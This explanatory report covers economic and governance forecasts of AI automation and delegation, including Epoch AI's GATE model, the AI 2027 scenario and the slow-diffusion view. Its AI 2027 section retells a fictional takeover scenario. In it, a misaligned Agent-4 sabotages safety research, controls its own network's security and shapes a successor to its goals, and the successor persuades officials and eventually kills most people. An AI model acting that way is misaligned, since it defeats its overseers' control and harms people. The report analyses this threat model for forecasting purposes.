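According to Epoch AI, the settings that matter most are the compute needed to automate every task, the FLOP gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. By default, the FLOP gap covers 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, between the first training run and full automation. If it covered only 40%, automation would start later and then advance faster.

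### What the simulations show

Epoch AI's *GATE*, the article that introduced the model in March 2025, has three main results. Investment in the world's supply of compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. The economy could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. While automation is under way, world output could grow 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. At 6% the economy doubles in about 12 years, and at 60% in less than 18 months.

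Epoch AI states that these conditional forecasts are not its own predictions, and that GATE is more useful for understanding broad patterns than for producing exact numbers. The result that most tasks become automatable within two decades also depends partly on the model's assumption that AI can eventually do every task given enough compute, so the simulations can only show how soon the economy would pay for that compute.

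In Epoch's follow-up three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that fast growth began earlier than they had expected. In the default simulation, world output could grow by more than 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, required automating 50% to 70% of tasks.

This is consistent with the idea that growth comes late, because growth depends on how quickly the automated share is rising as well as on its level. The planner invests heavily enough that AI takes over new tasks very quickly, so even the early steps produce fast growth.

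Potlogea and Ho then switched on three optional features that slow growth. The first reduced the benefit of research spending, because a company can't capture all the value of its discoveries. The second made investors unsure whether AI could ever automate more than 30% of tasks. The third kept displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three on and 40% of tasks automated, output still grew by 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their 20th-century peak. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

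They conclude that neither sceptics nor believers are justified in being confident. They contrast their results with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US output by less than 2% over ten years.

### Objections and replies

In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho themselves call this "extremely unlikely". In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that output would have to rise by that much on average across every sector, including hand mining in sub-Saharan Africa and low-skilled cleaning work in India. Fradkin doubted that anyone could expand housing or speed up clinical trials so quickly. Epoch's answer, that GATE shows patterns and not exact numbers, is reasonable for a tool meant to compare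 scenarios, but it also means that the default simulation's dates have little value as predictions.

The planner's spending is just as unrealistic. In March, Epoch AI reported that the planner immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, and acknowledged that this would not happen. In June, Potlogea and Ho estimated the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, which is less than 4% of $20 trillion and not all for AI.

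Potlogea and Ho reply that spending this much could still be worthwhile. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model's spending and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But the planner in the default simulation is certain that AI will eventually do every task, and real investors can't be. When the model included uncertainty and lower returns to research, the planner's initial spending fell from 24% to about 15% of world output, still over $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason for the remaining gap, and they accept that investors may see something that GATE leaves out.

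Golub also doubts that the world necessarily does too little AI research. A developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its discoveries, but it also doesn't pay for all the harm they might do, such as loss of control of weapons, so slower research could be better for society. He suggests adding taxes and subsidies to GATE so that policymakers could see how each changes the timing.

Another objection is that GATE lets software replace all human labour, including physical work. Software alone can't inspect a house or repair a power line. Epoch AI agrees that many tasks would require robots or other equipment, but the model doesn't limit how fast companies can build them. Epoch AI responds that the results up to full automation are usually similar even if AI can't do some tasks, as long as it can do a large enough share.

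Under the formula for effective labour, if AI could never do 20% of tasks and σ were 0.5, unlimited AI labour would make effective labour 25 times as high if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, or 5 times as high if they didn't. After that, effective labour could grow only as fast as the human workforce. An economy could still change enormously before reaching that limit, so robots may affect how long fast growth lasts more than whether it begins. But if most of the early tasks also needed robots, growth would pick up more slowly too.

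GATE also leaves out regulation. Its planner can use AI for loan assessment as soon as it is cheap enough, whereas a real bank might need permission from a regulator, a new contract with its supplier and a way to handle complaints. Erdil and colleagues say they may add rules that protect certain jobs, such as those of judges and lawyers, to a later version. The three optional features that Potlogea and Ho tested don't include regulation or the time companies need to reorganise. Even a company that is certain AI works and has plenty of money to buy it could be forbidden to use it.

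Economists also question GATE's use of one elasticity for every pair of tasks. In the podcast episode, Benzell asked how anyone could measure the elasticity between trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Fradkin replied that macroeconomists make this kind of simplification all the time. The default value also has a weak basis, because it comes from a review of studies on how easily American companies can substitute between labour and capital, not between tasks.

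The value of ρ determines how strongly unautomated tasks hold back the economy, as in the sceptics' weak-link argument. If ρ were −5, the lowest value GATE allows, automating half of all tasks and moving displaced workers to the rest would make effective labour only about 2.3 times as high, compared with almost 6 times at the default. Potlogea and Ho say that much tighter bottlenecks usually still allowed a large acceleration in the first five years. In the default simulation, though, the acceleration is partly due to the planner's huge investment.

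Golub objects that GATE keeps the elasticity fixed. An AI system that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff makes them more productive, but might later supervise or replace them. He thinks allowing for such changes could alter the model's main results. He also notes that automation can create new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. GATE has a fixed list of tasks, so it can't show people moving into jobs that don't exist yet.

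The link between compute and tasks is perhaps the weakest part of the model. Benzell wanted more explanation of why a given increase in compute should automate a particular share of tasks, and said he had no idea where the starting figure of 10% came from. The paper does explain that figure. World spending on compute had risen to about 0.1% of output by the 2000s, which in GATE implies that computers did about 10% of tasks. A separate study of American jobs gave a similar number. But a rough estimate of past automation can't show how much compute AI will need for the hardest tasks. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of good training data could also delay automation even when compute is plentiful.

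Other omissions could make GATE too cautious. It holds productivity constant, so AI doesn't speed up research in any field apart from computing, such as medicine or energy. It also leaves out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without many more chips. Potlogea and Ho see criticism of the model from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence, but this is a weak argument because errors in opposite directions need not be equally large. A better reason to take GATE seriously is that its formulas are public and critics can test their own assumptions in it.

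### No sectors and no measure of authority

GATE doesn't divide the economy into sectors, so it can't be used to predict when agents might run a power grid or a ministry. It orders tasks without identifying them, and Epoch AI takes no position on which come first, so loan assessment could be near the beginning or the end. A simulation in which AI can do half of all tasks in 2035 is consistent with banks having automated almost everything and power companies very little, or the reverse.

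The model also doesn't measure delegation. Its planner uses AI wherever the benefit exceeds the cost. The equations don't include who approves the result or whether anyone could take the work back, so the cautious bank and the committed bank would look the same in GATE.

GATE could represent human approval only as another task that takes up workers' time. At full automation, AI would be able to do that task too, but a bank or regulator could still require a person to do it.

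## Fast-timeline scenarios: control handed over within a few years

Some forecasters expect companies and governments to stop requiring human approval of AI agents' actions soon after AI learns to do AI research. They argue that progress will then become so fast that anyone who waits for approval will fall behind a rival. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes this scenario step by step from 2025 to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published it.

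Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started again many times. In a footnote, they say that it shows roughly their "mode", the single most likely course, and that their median date for human-level AI was somewhat later. The median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that human-level AI will have arrived. It is often later than the mode, because human-level AI might be delayed for decades but can't arrive before today. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing.

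### How AI research speeds up

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Before OpenBrain sells its best models, it uses them to improve the next ones. The scenario depends on this feedback, which GATE leaves out.

Kokotajlo and colleagues use a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 25 by August and 50 in September.

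These figures are lower than the number of AI workers might suggest. In September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, but they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. The multiplier also covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. Good ideas also run out, and if human researchers would have exhausted a line of improvement in five to ten years, the AIs would exhaust it in 18 to 37 days at a multiplier of 100.

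AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. In its scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task during 2027. This could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### What people hand over before the vote

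In the scenario *AI 2027*, people begin by delegating shopping to AI agents. The agents ask users to confirm purchases in mid-2025, but over the next few years people let them make small purchases without asking. In late 2026 the US Department of Defense hires OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, for cyber operations, data analysis and research, although the department's procurement process slows the work.

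OpenBrain delegates much faster. By January 2027 each of its researchers is in effect managing a team of Agent-2 copies. In March the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which take over the coding. By June most of the staff can't contribute anything useful, and the best researchers work longer and longer hours to keep up. In September Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily operation and its cybersecurity, including the security of the network Agent-4 itself runs on. OpenBrain gives it the security work because it is better at hacking than any person and the company fears Chinese spies.

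Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their research and asks the company to stop using it. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo about Agent-4 to the press. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives to decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4.

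### Two endings with similar delegation

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. In November 2027 OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in areas such as power plants, data centres, product development, lobbying and defence research. By December cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress consult it for hours a day. AI 2027 describes December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

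During 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they set aside their discomfort about removing humans from military decisions. Both countries create special economic zones where AI plans production and directs factory workers through their phones. In 2029, the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace treaty and the creation of a joint successor AI. In mid-2030, the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

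In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then questions isolated copies until they contradict one another. It shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The president merges the leading American AI projects into OpenBrain to protect its lead. By January 2028 the company has an aligned model, Safer-2, and the handover soon resumes.

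| What passes to AI | Who hands it over | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the next AI system | OpenBrain | Agent-4, by November 2027 | Safer-3, by April 2028 |
| Advice to national leaders | President and senior officials | Agent-5, December 2027 | Safer-3, February 2028 |
| Direction of factories and robot production | US government, OpenBrain and investors | Agent-5, during 2028 | Safer-3 and Safer-4, February to May 2028 |
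| Military roles | Commanders and political leaders | Agent-5, during 2028 | Growing trust in Safer-4, from May 2028 |
| Negotiation with China | Both governments | Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, 2029 | Safer-4 and its Chinese counterpart, June and July 2028 |
| Management of mass job losses | Government | Agent-5, mid-2028 | Safer-4, October 2028 |

The slowdown ending delays the use of AI advice by only about two months, and it may even bring industrial delegation forward. Robot output reaches a million a month by the end of 2028 in the race ending, while planners in the slowdown ending expect to reach that level by mid-2028.

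The endings differ in whether the systems are aligned when people come to rely on them. Even in the slowdown ending, AI writes most of the safety tests for Safer-4, and the human researchers know that they would discover a mistake too late. Safer-4 still obeys the committee, so committee members keep power that everyone else has lost. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not recommending this ending either.

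Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions in mid-2028, but officials almost always accept its proposals. A count of decisions made without human approval would exclude these decisions, as it would exclude loans approved by an officer who has 29 seconds to review each one.

### How the forecast has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), in which Lifland and Kokotajlo check their own scenario, estimates that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, and OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

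The 65% figure is an average by category, chosen because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power. A simple mean of the individual predictions gives 75%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts for an "automated coder" more than once. They define this as AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's median for a slightly stronger milestone was 2030 when *AI 2027* appeared, so his latest forecast is close to his original one.

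The main reason for the April change was faster growth in time horizons, meaning the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

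In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), added a method based on "coding uplift", the number of times faster that engineers work with AI. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 now and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. That requires 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. But nobody knows the current uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a study by the research organisation METR, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from there would delay the automated coder until spring 2030. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated an uplift of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 4, with a doubling time of three and a half months,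 the automated coder would arrive in only nine months, though the authors suspect that the staff overestimate.

The full model gives slightly earlier dates than in April. Halstead thinks it is overconfident and lowers the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The authors' dates are now conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so a deliberate pause wouldn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

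The August update also raised the estimated pace to 70–90% of the scenario's. The authors think their section on coding automation in early 2026 was accurate. The next section predicted that China would merge its AI projects and concentrate computing power on them, which mostly hasn't happened. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns.

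### The handover dates at 75% pace

Kokotajlo uses a pace of about 75% for his own forecast. At that pace, three months of the scenario take four months in reality, so each new date is:

new date = April 2025 + (months from April 2025 to the scenario date ÷ 0.75)

AI 2027 was published in April 2025. In the story, OpenBrain finishes automating coding in March 2027, but a later passage dates its automated coder to January 2027. January fits the published estimate of "mid-2027" because it is 21 months after April 2025, and dividing 21 by 0.75 gives 28 months, or August 2027. In the table, June stands for the middle of a year and December for its end.

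| Event | Scenario date | Months from April 2025 | Months at 75% pace | New date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | January 2027 | 21 | 28 | August 2027 |
| Most OpenBrain staff no longer useful | June 2027 | 26 | 35 | March 2028 |
| Agent-4 runs company security | September 2027 | 29 | 39 | July 2028 |
| Oversight Committee votes | October 2027 | 30 | 40 | August 2028 |
| Agent-5 gains wider autonomy (race) | November 2027 | 31 | 41 | September 2028 |
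| Agent-5 advises national leaders (race) | December 2027 | 32 | 43 | November 2028 |
| Safer-3 advises the president (slowdown) | February 2028 | 34 | 45 | January 2029 |
| AIs negotiate a treaty (slowdown) | July 2028 | 39 | 52 | August 2029 |
| A million robots a month (race) | December 2028 | 44 | 59 | March 2030 |
| AI takeover (race) | June 2030 | 62 | 83 | March 2032 |

The date when people lose their last plausible chance of control moves from December 2027 to November 2028. It would be April 2028 at a 90% pace and February 2029 at a 70% pace.

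Even these later dates may be too early. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. At a 65% pace, they had estimated that the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moved that period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

The pace is also based on measures such as test scores, revenue and computing power, which don't track how fast a general or a cabinet secretary would hand over authority, so applying 75% to the political steps is a guess. Election dates also don't shift with AI progress. On the new dates, the committee would vote during a presidential campaign, and Agent-5 would be winning over senior officials just as many of them were preparing to leave office.

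### Scenarios that don't predict a takeover

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's newest scenario, published in July 2026, describes what the group wants to happen. The American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development have already criticised the plan.

Even with the delay, people would hand over nearly all work to AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. The plan aims to keep these changes reversible, so that people could take the work back.

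Other groups use scenarios to prepare for several possible futures. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policymakers five "plausible and stretching" scenarios so they can test whether a policy would work in all of them. The think tank CFG also has five, arranged by how fast AI progresses and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. *AI 2027* would be near the extremes of fast progress and few developers. CFG's "Plateau" scenario is at the slow end, with models in 2026 still making basic reasoning errors because good training data has run short. The rapid improvement in coding agents that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their forecasts in April is evidence against that scenario, at least for programming.

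Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a workshop planned for July 2026, in which people from unions, industry and civil society would imagine themselves in a slow and a fast version of 2030. They would then work out what to start doing in 2026 that would help in either. Both versions draw partly on a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that models different levels of AI capability.

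Such exercises can prepare a ministry for events it thinks unlikely, but they can't show when those events will happen. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is easier to test. It rejects the *AI 2027* forecast and predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. A twofold coding uplift wouldn't settle the dispute, because AI research also depends on experiments and computing power, and people could disagree about what counts as meaningful.

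### Would institutions hand over power this quickly?

Large institutions rarely trust a new system with important decisions within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues include some of this delay in their scenario, where the Pentagon is slow to adopt AI in 2026 and new medicines still move slowly through the American regulator in 2028. But they think competition would overcome the delays that matter most. Members of the Oversight Committee hear that a pause could give China the lead, and officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who use it. Governments also waive rules that get in the way of new factories in the special economic zones.

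The scenario also depends on the agreement of very few people. Ten committee members decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and one company and a few hundred senior officials could account for most of the later delegation. The rest of the economy can lag far behind. In October 2027, AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point over the year, yet two months later people have nearly lost control. If events followed this course, surveys of how many companies use agents would give little warning, and slow adoption by banks and hospitals would offer little protection.

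The argument from competition is weaker than it looks. In the slowdown ending, the same committee faces the same two-month gap and votes to slow down, so even the authors find it plausible that decision-makers would choose caution. The evidence on how close the race is also seems mixed. In February the AI Futures Project judged that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. A smaller lead would make a pause riskier for any one company. But China has not merged its AI projects, and the August update puts its best models about four months behind on one index, and probably further behind in reality. If the American government believed in that lead, it would have more time to check its systems.

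Competition rewards delegation only when the AI does the job better than the people it replaces. A bank that let an unreliable agent approve loans would lose money to a more careful rival. *AI 2027* mostly avoids this difficulty because Agent-5 can outperform top experts in almost any field before officials start to depend on it. If AI improved more gradually and unevenly, competition would push organisations to delegate some tasks quickly and keep people in charge of others for much longer.

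## The slow-diffusion view: decades between capability and delegation

Some researchers expect AI to become far more capable but think organisations will take decades to trust it with anything critical. They argue that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use after its invention, has its own speed limits. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. They describe this as their median outcome but don't put a probability on it.

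Their argument doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was no new reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to disagree.

### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into products, such as a code editor. Early adopters then learn to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt.

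For the loan bank, invention would be a model that can assess an application. A supplier would then have to connect it to the bank's files and make it record its reasons. Loan officers would learn which of its assessments to trust. Finally, the bank would rewrite its approval rules, retrain its staff and agree with its regulator on who is responsible for a bad loan. A better model might shorten the first two stages, but it would not speed up the bank's legal work.

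Electrification shows how long adaptation can take. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed their hiring and training. They could learn what worked only by experimenting.

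Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers reached 20% of adults in three years, so AI appears to have spread faster when measured by number of users. But computers were expensive, and measuring by hours of use might show that they spread faster than AI.

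### Why critical sectors would come last

The case for delay is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. For an earlier paper, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Finance uses somewhat newer methods, but gradient boosting, the most common technique in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, dates from around 2000.

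One reason for the caution is that complex systems can pass their tests and then fail in use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

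Learning from experience is also slow when each mistake can hurt someone. By playing against itself, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours. Developers of self-driving cars also repeated a cycle of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but this took over two decades because they could put only a few more cars on the road at each step.

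This problem is worse in sectors where comparable decisions are less frequent. Suppose a bank wants to be 95% sure that its loan agent makes a ruinous mistake less than once in 100,000 decisions. It needs about 300,000 trial decisions without such a mistake, which takes ten months at 1,000 applications a day. A power grid control room that makes ten comparable decisions a day would need 82 years to complete as many trials. Simulations could shorten the wait, but only if they reproduce the rare conditions that cause accidents.

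An organisation may need time to adapt before it can use even a proven system. Much of what staff know about their work isn't written down, and privacy rules can prevent one hospital's AI from learning from another's records. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard keeping a human in the loop to approve every action as an extreme form of oversight, which usually either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe rival. Even with slow diffusion, they expect companies to rely more on audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Much of this would still count as delegation, but people could take the authority back.

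They also doubt that competition favours reckless companies. Waymo had the most cautious reputation among four large developers of self-driving cars, and it has done best. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, though, and the public can see a car crash, whereas a bank whose agent makes bad loans might gain customers for years before anyone notices.

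### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu put a number on AI's near-term effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It is an early estimate, from before companies used agents widely. He applied Hulten's theorem, which implies that a small cost saving on one task raises the whole economy's productivity in proportion to that task's share of total costs:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those profitable to automate within ten years × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

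With his numbers, that is:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Out of every $1,000 of work, he calculates that tasks worth $199 are exposed to AI, and that companies would find it profitable to automate $46 worth of them within the decade. Labour accounts for $26 of that, and AI saves 27% of the $26, or $7. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes this gain as less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and cites a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

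The 27% saving is the average of two early studies, and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) argues that both would probably find larger effects with newer models. In a follow-up with consultants, data analysts and managers, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), each year of progress in AI models cut task time by 8%. Extrapolating this over ten years gave an average productivity effect of 175%. The follow-up multiplies that by the exposed share and labour's share to get a gain of about 20%.

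That result is too high because the calculation leaves out the share of tasks that are profitable to automate and treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, which cuts the labour cost of a task by 64%. With a 64% saving and Acemoglu's other numbers, productivity rises by 1.7%, more than double his estimate but still modest.

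The shares of tasks matter more. If AI could do half of all tasks, and 80% of those were profitable to automate, the same 64% saving would raise productivity by over 14%. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from a 2023 assessment of language models, which could then do little without a person guiding each step. His 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a system built for one task. An agent that arrives in an update to the bank's existing software could cost much less, so both numbers are probably too low now.

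But the savings may be smaller. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that complex work that depends on context will be harder to automate. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) adds the costs of checking the AI's work, accepting liability for it and connecting the AI to other systems. If a loan officer takes half as long to check a decision as to make it, the bank can save at most half of the officer's time.

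### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti use the same complementary-tasks formula as GATE but usually get much slower growth. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of some tasks, which now account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

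Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 0.3, whereas GATE's default is about 0.61. The formula gives very different results for the two values:

| What AI does without limit | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.9% higher | 3% higher |
| Half of all paid work (33%) | 19% higher | 87% higher |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 3.6 times as high | 100 times as high |

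Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on American history, in which better machines raised productivity mainly because people kept finding new tasks for them. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

They measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far businesses had automated each one over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT judged.

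They then simulated two futures. In one, automation continues at its historical pace. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, then becomes explosive before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, raised the fast case's growth rate for 2040 to 13% and concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly".

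The elasticity only partly explains why GATE produces faster growth. GATE's planner can invest a fifth of world output in AI as soon as the simulation begins, whereas Jones and Tonetti fix investment in ordinary capital at 20% of output and base the pace of automation on the past. GATE also assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives the underlying argument for fast growth, which is that companies can copy digital workers far more quickly than a human workforce can grow, and a few years' delay in building them makes little difference. GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model both contain a feedback loop between automation and growth, but they differ in how quickly it starts and how long tasks still done by humans slow it down.

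Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the tasks that limit output, and that robots will match a typical worker at general labour around 2030. The first point is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation shows the same thing. The 2030 date is much less certain, because it relies partly on extending the trend in software tasks to physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect that some jobs, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night or rewiring an old building, will need people for several decades.

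Economic growth can stay slow even if people delegate many decisions to AI agents. If banks handed all lending decisions to agents, output might hardly change, because people would still have to build the houses that the loans pay for. The weak-link argument is better evidence about when economic growth will accelerate than about when a critical sector will depend on AI.

### What a panel of experts expects

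The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

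The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

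Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Including it would move the date by which experts see an even chance to the late 2050s. But they also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century, or about 20% overall. That is large enough to matter to a power company planning equipment that will last 30 years.

Experts expect AI to matter a great deal even without AGI. They gave a 35% chance that its impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, and a further 35% chance that it would be greater. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that they expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%, though those hours need not involve any delegation.

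The panel's record on near-term progress is a reason for caution about its later dates. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent results suggested the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented that 33% meant solving 5 problems out of 15, only two more than the earlier leading models had solved between them.

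Experts made a similar error about time horizons. In spring 2026 they predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. This is evidence that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't show that they underestimate how quickly a ministry or a power company will use it.

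### Could agents spread faster than electricity did?

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI agents need no new wires or factories. A supplier can add one to software that a bank already uses, and the bank's records are already digital. If the agent can follow written instructions, adopting it may also require less reorganisation than adopting electric motors did.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably sped up diffusion slightly, but think it mostly makes change feel faster, because everyone must now keep deciding whether to use AI.

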